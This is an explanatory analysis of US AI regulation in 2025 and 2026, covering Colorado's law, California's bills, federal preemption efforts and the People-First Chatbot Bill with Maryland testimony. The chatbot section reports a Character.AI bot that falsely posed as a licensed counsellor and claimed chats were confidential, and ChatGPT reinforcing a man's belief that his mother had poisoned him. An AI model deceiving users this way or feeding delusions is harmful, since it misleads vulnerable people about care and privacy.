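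Fu and Phillips-Robins offer a sensible way to divide AI regulation between Congress and the states. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of AI models, which is a national industry, and that states are well placed to regulate many uses of AI, such as assessing mortgage applications. In their view, Congress should restrain a single state only if its law is unusual, flawed and likely to become the standard everywhere. Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food met those conditions, and Congress overrode it within a month after it took effect. In September 2025 they thought Colorado's AI law arguably met the first two conditions but not the third, since no other state had followed.

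The moratorium had too many opponents in both parties to survive. Seventeen Republican governors wrote against it, as did 40 attorneys general, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025). Phil Weiser helped lead the attorneys general's letter eleven days after recommending a delay to Colorado's own law. These positions are compatible, because a state can want to revise its law and still want to keep its power to legislate. In July the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, according to the National Consumers League's *Trump's Attempt to Nullify State AI Regulations Is a Disaster for Consumers*.

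### California's laws of October 2025

Three months later, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several technology bills. In Consumer Federation of America's *California Enacts Suite of Innovative Tech Regulations* (2025), Winters said this was "exactly why states need the freedom to step in". He said the "straightforward bills" would provide concrete protections.

One of them, AB 325, deals with shared pricing software, as did the rent bill that Colorado's governor had vetoed in May. Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing on prices, but a renter who sues landlords for sharing such software will rarely have evidence of an agreement at the start of the case.

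CFA summarised AB 325 as a ban on pricing algorithms trained on competitors' non-public data. The statute instead prohibits businesses from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It does not ban the software itself, but it covers algorithms that use either public or private data about competitors.

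AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. The renter must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and later prove the agreement, but her complaint no longer has to include facts suggesting that the landlords did not act independently. CFA had testified on similar bills in Oregon, Colorado and Maryland, so AB 325 is a fair example of an idea that failed in one state and succeeded in another.

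The other laws CFA praised were more varied:

- AB 489 prohibits AI systems from posing as licensed medical professionals.
- SB 566 requires web browsers to let people send a single signal telling websites not to sell their data.
- AB 621 strengthens the right of victims to sue over sexual deepfakes.
- SB 361 requires data brokers to report more about what they do.
- AB 56 requires warning labels on social media platforms.

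Unlike these, AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have ensured that a rejected renter was told that software had scored her. According to EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the bill would have required companies to test their automated decision systems, tell people before using one to make an important decision about them, and explain the decision afterwards. EPIC and 47 other groups supported it, and the Assembly passed it on 3 June 2025. Winters and CFA have no known position on it.

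Business groups fought Bauer-Kahan's bill in the Senate. By August, she had removed a right to opt out of automated decisions and given developers five years before they needed outside audits. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies still objected that the bill covered firms with a single employee and allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation even when nobody was harmed. They wanted to exempt firms with 100 employees or fewer. This complaint was stronger than their claim that the bill might cover ordinary calendar software, since it applied only to systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation using methods such as machine learning or statistics. They also wanted to limit the bill to systems that fully replace human judgement, which would have opened the same rubber-stamp loophole that CFA and its allies had opposed in Connecticut.

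AB 1018 probably died when the legislature's two-year session ended on 31 August 2026. It is missing from *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), which lists important bills that passed but is not complete. Legislators did pass some narrower bills, including SB 947, which would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and AB 1405, which would set up a state register of AI auditors. Both still needed Newsom's signature in early September.

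### What other states did after Colorado

Colorado's law never took effect, so it could not serve as a laboratory test that other states could watch before deciding whether to copy it. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, almost a year before Colorado's was due to start. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that Youngkin called the bill "burdensome" to industry, which was a prediction about costs that no company had yet had to bear.

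In 2025, Utah narrowed the disclosure duties in its AI law and added protection for companies that follow recognised frameworks. Unlike Colorado's law, Utah's had been in force since May 2024, so legislators had some experience to draw on, but it is unclear how much that experience influenced them.

Connecticut's governor signed a law on 29 May 2026 that combines several narrower measures, after broader bills failed in 2024 and 2025, according to Pozza and colleagues. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment. Employers must tell applicants and workers that they are using such a system, what it is for and what personal data it uses. Other parts of the law cover chatbots, AI-generated media and whistleblowers, with start dates from October 2026 to January 2028.

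Two of the employment provisions deal with discrimination. An employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software, and a court may count testing for bias in the employer's favour. This is a good compromise in the dispute over affirmative defences, because it gives companies a reason to test but does not let them escape liability just by showing that they did. However, these rules apply only to work, so they do not help the rejected renter or the man refused a car loan.

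It is hard to tell how much of this came from legislators learning and how much from lobbying. Business groups wanted narrower laws and largely got them, but legislators may have found their arguments convincing. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* argues that even failed and vetoed bills offer lessons. Legislators can learn from them which definitions cause trouble and which compromises can pass, but not whether an impact assessment reduces discrimination or what it costs.

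New York City's law on hiring software is more useful as evidence because it took effect, and researchers could see that employers were ignoring it. Winters could reasonably say that opponents stopped Colorado's law before it could produce similar evidence. If so, states need the freedom to pass these laws, and they also need to keep some of them in force long enough to study them.

### Renewed federal pressure on state laws

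The Trump administration kept trying to limit state AI laws after the Senate vote. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed tying federal money to how heavily a state regulated AI. In *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Consumer Federation of America, Winters called this an attempt to revive the "soundly defeated" moratorium.

President Trump went further with an executive order in December. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to cut broadband funding for states that had passed them, according to MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state laws. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argues that the commission has no authority to impose such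 a standard on AI companies.

In Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025), Winters called the order "unworkable" and said its aim was to "punish and intimidate state lawmakers". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit was real. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado. The White House published a policy framework in March 2026. In Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Comment on White House National AI Policy Framework* (2026), Winters welcomed its stated aim of protecting people from AI scams, but objected to its position on preemption and asked for more money for state and federal consumer agencies.

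In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that treated some efforts to avoid discriminatory results as possible deception. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the agency cited Colorado's law as an example of a law that might expose a company to federal liability. On this theory, a developer that changed its system's output to comply with Colorado's law might be deceiving its customers, and federal law would override the state's.

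Winters and a colleague, Emily Peterson-Cassin, asked the FTC to withdraw the whole statement. They pointed out that the FTC Act has no express provision overriding state AI laws, as the agency acknowledged, and argued that only Congress can decide when an agency may override state law (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). They were right that a non-binding statement cannot change the law. But the missing provision does not settle the matter, because courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law by implication. The FTC would have to persuade a court that the federal and state laws conflict.

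In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which came closer to the national standard that Winters had said was Congress's job. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the draft would bar states and local governments from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Winters opposed it in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), saying it would let AI companies "do whatever they want with impunity". He wanted Congress to pass separate bills on privacy, scams, chatbots, pricing and data centres instead.

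CFA also joined more than 130 other organisations in signing a letter that asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress*, 2026). This would guarantee everyone some protection, but it does not fit well with what Winters wrote in 2025. A national standard will not settle conflicts between states if every state can add its own duties. Winters did not sign the letter personally, and he has not said how he would resolve this.

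The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) wrote its *Blueprint for a Consumer-First 120th Congress* in June 2026 and published it again on 10 November, after the midterm elections. The blueprint asks Congress for a privacy law with a private right of action, a ban on data brokers, restrictions on unfair pricing algorithms and hearings on White House interference in state legislation. Its chapter on AI and privacy has no general proposal on automated decisions in hiring, housing or lending, which leaves the central subject of the Colorado law to the states. In September, CFA also published *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, a proposal focused on everyday concerns such as privacy, fairness, safety and affordability.

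On 18 November, CFA released a toolkit for city and county governments, naming Winters as its expert on the subject. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Consumer group releases toolkit urging local governments to rein in AI harms* (2026) describes the toolkit's main themes as transparency, responsible use of technology by government, and easy ways for residents to report harm. CFA encouraged local officials to borrow policies that had worked elsewhere, which extends the idea of states as policy laboratories to local governments. The House draft would probably leave most such policies in place, since they concern how governments and companies use AI rather than how developers build it.

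## Chatbot bills in the states, 2025 and 2026

From mid-2025, Winters also worked on chatbots. A chatbot can give dangerous advice, and its maker can keep and exploit whatever the user types. These problems can arise even when the chatbot makes no decision about the user, such as scoring a tenant or refusing a loan.

On 11 June 2025 CFA filed a complaint about chatbots that posed as mental health professionals, and asked for an investigation. Winters (2026) described CFA's research from that year in *Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America*. One "therapist" on Character.AI, a site where users create their own chatbot characters, introduced itself as a licensed counsellor who had worked since 1999. When the user asked about privacy, it replied that "anything you share with me is confidential" unless a legal process required disclosure. But neither Character.AI nor Meta, whose chatbots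 CFA also examined, offered confidentiality. Both companies' terms let them use what people typed for purposes such as product development and marketing.

The same autumn, California passed AB 489, which bans AI systems from posing as medical professionals and also covers how companies advertise them. CFA praised the ban in October 2025. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) also describes two broader chatbot bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, SB 243, which covers "companion" chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, tell users that they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and remind known minors of this every three hours. Injured users can sue. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in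 2025* reports that prominent child safety groups withdrew their support and backed AB 1064 instead.

AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. His reading was plausible, since almost any general chatbot can foreseeably give a harmful answer.

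### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In January 2026, Winters, Kara Williams of EPIC and Brendan Bouffard of the children's group Fairplay published a model chatbot bill that lawmakers in any state can adapt. More than 70 organisations endorsed it. In EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), Winters called the approach "workable, designed to withstand challenges, and genuinely protective".

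*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates information "in a manner that simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation", and a provider as "any person creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot". The model bill therefore covers all chatbots, while SB 243 covers only companion chatbots.

Its longest section concerns data. A provider may not use a person's chat log to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, but can still show advertisements unrelated to the conversation. It may not sell chat logs, train its models on what minors type, or train them on what adults type without clear consent. It also needs consent before it uses personal data from elsewhere to shape the chatbot's answers. The text stops governments from compelling access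 to chats without a warrant, but does not directly stop a company from volunteering the logs. This is narrower than the summary, according to which companies cannot give police access to chats without a warrant.

Two rules deal with deception. A provider may not use any term suggesting that output comes from a licensed doctor, lawyer, accountant or similar professional, or is equivalent to their work. The same clause prohibits claims that a chat is confidential, which would cover the reply from the Character.AI "therapist". The provider must also notify users that they are talking to a chatbot before it produces any output, every hour after that, and whenever they ask whether it is a real person.

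Under the safety section, the state attorney general would decide which risks providers had to assess each month and what they had to do about them. The attorney general, district attorneys and municipalities could all enforce the bill. Users could sue over the data and deception rules but not over the safety section. A court could award users $5,000 for each data violation, or their actual losses if greater. For the deception rules, the $5,000 covered all violations together.

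Winters and colleagues revised the model bill in June and defined the harms in the bill itself. "Covered harm" now means "death, a suicide attempt, or a psychiatric emergency resulting in urgent medical treatment". Providers must also assess the risk of compulsive use and of emotional dependence, in which a person relies on a chatbot "as a primary source of emotional support or social connection". If a provider knows or should know that a user is under 18, it must switch off any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of these harms.

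The June revision is often stronger than the January text, but it weakens some protections for adults. The January text required providers to follow the attorney general's rules for reducing risks to all users. The June text still requires them to assess risks to all users, but they must disable features only for minors. It also limits only the profiling of emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities, whereas the January limits covered personality and behaviour in general.

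### Winters's testimony in Maryland

Maryland legislators introduced a version of the model as HB 1250 and SB 827. Winters testified in person for both bills, before a House committee on 3 March 2026 and a Senate committee on 12 March. The General Assembly recorded fourteen witnesses in favour at the House hearing, including the sponsor, and fourteen against. The opponents included technology groups, retailers, bankers, insurers, film studios and video game companies, which suggests that businesses in many industries thought the bill might cover them.

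Winters named four problems in his written testimony.

1. Companies target people with advertising based on chats that seem private. Meta and OpenAI had both announced advertising in or around their chatbots.
2. People harmed by foreseeable risks have no explicit way to seek compensation.
3. Chatbots present themselves as licensed health workers or lawyers.
4. Companies such as OpenAI apply their safety procedures inconsistently.

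On the first point, he said that without the bill "people have no power over this data". This was an exaggeration, because Maryland's general privacy law had been in force since October 2025. On the fourth, he cited a Canadian inquiry into what OpenAI had known about a murderer before the crime. The model bill does not explicitly require warning anyone about a dangerous user, though an attorney general's rules might, so the example is a better argument for safety planning in general than for this text.

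Winters said that with social media, lawmakers had waited too long and relied on "promises from tech CEOs". He repeated this in his testimony for HB 883, a narrower Maryland bill on chatbots that claim to be qualified health professionals. He also cited a Stanford study that found language models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some critical conditions. In *Oppose HB 883* (2026), the technology trade group Chamber of Progress agreed that such impersonation was the right target but said the bill's other duties would apply to voice assistants and coding tools.

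### What an injured user would have to prove

Winters used the example of a clothes dryer to explain the second problem. If a faulty heat sensor causes a fire, the owner can hold the manufacturer responsible, and he thinks someone harmed by a chatbot without "simple and foreseeable safeguards" should be able to do the same.

Suppose a man with epilepsy asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his medication, and it says yes. He stops, has a seizure and breaks his arm.

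Without the model bill, he would probably sue for negligence. He would have to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing or describing the chatbot, and that this failure caused his injury. The second is the hardest to prove, because the company holds the test results. It might show that it had tested thousands of medical questions and trained the chatbot to refer people to a doctor. If a careful company could have done no more, he would lose, even though the advice was wrong. NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed a similar Illinois bill, supports this result because it thinks liability should follow "actual wrongdoing, not mere causation".

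He could also sue under product liability law, which does not always require proof of carelessness. But he would have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and that this one was defective. Winters wants the statute to settle whether chatbots are products, so that it is not "a litigation argument every time".

The model bill settles the question and goes further, making a provider pay for any injury it causes to a user through its chatbot, even if it took "all reasonable care". Read literally, it requires the man to prove only that he used the chatbot, that he was injured and that the provider caused the injury through the chatbot. The company's testing would not be a defence. Causation could still be difficult to prove, because the company might show that he had already decided to stop his medication or had ignored a warning. NetChoice complains that the Illinois bill does not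 specify how courts should treat such cases.

This makes the dryer a poor comparison for the text as written. The dryer's owner has to show that the sensor was faulty, but the liability clause does not mention a defect. Winters's example of a company that left out simple safeguards would often already be a strong negligence case. A court might read a defect requirement into the clause because the next line refers to product liability actions. Still, legislators who find the dryer comparison persuasive would do better to write the requirement in.

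The clause also does not cover some of the cases cited in its support. Bouffard's testimony for Fairplay (2026) described a Connecticut man who killed his mother after ChatGPT told him that she had tried to poison him. Because the mother was not the user, her family could not rely on this clause and would need existing law, which the model leaves in place.

### The objections

In TechNet's letter on HB 1250, Durkin (2026) said that strict liability would drive chatbot providers out of Maryland or make them restrict their products. TechNet represents technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. CCIA's *HB 1250* (2026), from another trade group, made a similar prediction. A company that pays for every injury still has a reason to prevent injuries. But it also has a reason to stop answering medical questions, including those where its answers help people, because it pays for the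 bad answers and earns little from the good ones. CCIA wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For the man with epilepsy, that is probably the provider, but it may be the user if he deliberately worked around the safeguards.

The complaint about breadth is stronger. Chamber of Progress' *Oppose HB 1250* (2026) pointed out that a mathematics tutor and a package-tracking service would face the same liability as a companion chatbot. The video game industry said that players already know the characters are artificial and that hourly warnings would spoil the game. EPIC prefers broad definitions because new products soon escape narrow ones. Yet EPIC's (2026) proposed amendments to HB 952, a Maryland bill about companion chatbots, kept exemptions for customer service and some video game characters. The model could include similar exemptions without losing its main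 purpose.

Several trade groups also said that a ban on "financial, legal, or medical advice" might stop a chatbot from explaining a hospital bill or a clause in a lease. This seems a fair criticism of the Maryland wording they quoted. It is a weaker criticism of the model bill, which prohibits companies from implying that a licensed professional backs the answer, so a chatbot could still explain the lease as long as it did not pose as a lawyer.

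On advertising, TechNet argued that the bill would remove "a primary revenue model" for free services and that it did not explain what harm relevant advertisements cause. EPIC gave the example of a teenager who tells a chatbot about disordered eating and might then see an advertisement for a weight-loss drug. TechNet's claim about revenue also looks premature, because Meta and OpenAI had only recently announced their advertising plans. Still, free services may come to depend on this income, and losing those services would most hurt people who cannot afford a subscription.

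The groups called monthly testing impractical because the number of possible conversations is effectively infinite. Companies can't test every conversation, but they can test a sample, as makers of other complicated products do. The groups' objection to hourly notices is harder to answer. CCIA expects people to ignore the notices, as they ignore cookie notices, and the bill's supporters offered no evidence that repeating them works. TechNet and others also objected that the bill defined consent differently from Maryland's new privacy law. Legislators could fix this by using the same definition in both.

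TechNet argues that private lawsuits are often frivolous and mainly benefit lawyers. Durkin made this argument about HB 952, and wanted only the attorney general to enforce it. That arrangement can leave enforcement understaffed, as in Colorado, where the legislature budgeted for two-fifths of one employee. But damages under the model bill could be very large. If a company used the chat logs of 10,000 people for advertising, and each won $5,000 for one violation, the company would owe $50 million even if nobody had lost any money.

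### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the power of American governments to restrict speech, and courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. Winters and his co-authors wrote that they had drafted the model bill to survive industry lawsuits. They reused language from existing laws and bills where possible, and included a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

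They also mostly avoided rules about what chatbots may discuss or who may use them. EPIC (2026) told the House committee that HB 1250 was on "strong constitutional footing" because it dealt with privacy, transparency and basic safety measures. In its letter on HB 952, EPIC warned legislators that a rule about outputs that "relate to" self-harm would also cover outputs that discourage it, and that a rule about outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses" might cover a weather forecast. EPIC suggested targeting outputs that encourage suicide, because a company is unlikely to defend those as its own speech.

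This approach works best for the privacy rules. The ban on posing as a professional regulates words, but courts give misleading commercial claims little protection. The liability clause is more open to a free-speech challenge. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, told the House committee that courts do not impose strict liability on books or films for the ideas they convey. Ben Yelin, a policy specialist at the University of Maryland, testified that HB 1250 regulates product safety and conduct, not expression. In many of the cases that supporters cite, however, the danger came from the product's words. EPIC acknowledges that this area of law is unsettled.

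The June revision may have introduced a vagueness problem. One of its examples of emotional dependence is a user who expresses distress at the prospect of losing access to the chatbot. Many people would be upset to lose a product they like, so the attorney general's rules would have to distinguish dependence from ordinary enthusiasm.

### Narrower bills, and a version in Congress

By July 2026, legislators had introduced the model bill in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, according to the Consumer Federation of America (CFA)'s *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). CFA did not report that any of the seven states had passed it.

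Maryland's more modest option, HB 952, had reached a Senate committee by 24 March. It required warnings, a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and protections for minors against sexual material. EPIC called these safeguards important but "far from sufficient", and asked the committee to add limits on advertising, regular testing and a liability clause much like the model bill's. With those additions, legislators who wanted a modest bill would have had to accept the liability clause, the most disputed part of the larger bill.

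California went further on children's safety in September 2026 with SB 1119, which passed the state Senate 39 to 0. The law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. A company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could face liability if it fails to act. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. OpenAI's support suggests that some of the industry will accept substantial duties towards children, but it does not show that the company would accept the People-First model, which would also restrict advertising aimed at adults and make companies pay for injuries even if they had taken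 care.

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced a federal version on 9 July. Winters praised its "straightforward enforcement mechanisms". The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), H.R. 9619, excludes tools limited to a narrow purpose, which would probably exempt the package-tracking service. It is harsher on companies in other ways. Users could sue a provider for failing to disable unsafe features for minors, with damages of at least $250,000 if the failure led to a death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency.

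| | Model, January 2026 | Model, June 2026 | H.R. 9619, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Anything that simulates conversation | Same | Open-ended chatbots; narrow tools excluded |
| Chat logs for targeted advertising | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Longest storage of chat logs | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years, with deletion on request |
| Risk assessment | Monthly; attorney general defines the harms | Bill defines the harms; results published at least quarterly | Monthly; results published at least quarterly |
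| Duty to act on risks | For all users, as rules require | Disable risky features for minors | Disable risky features for minors |
| Damages for each data violation | $5,000, or actual losses if greater | Same | Actual losses, or up to $10,000 |
| Liability despite reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026) says the bill expressly protects state laws and ongoing lawsuits against chatbot companies. The bill would therefore set a minimum that states could exceed, as CFA and its allies had asked Congress to do for AI in general. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9619 (119th) Legislative Design*, a page on a bill-tracking site, says the bill is before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.
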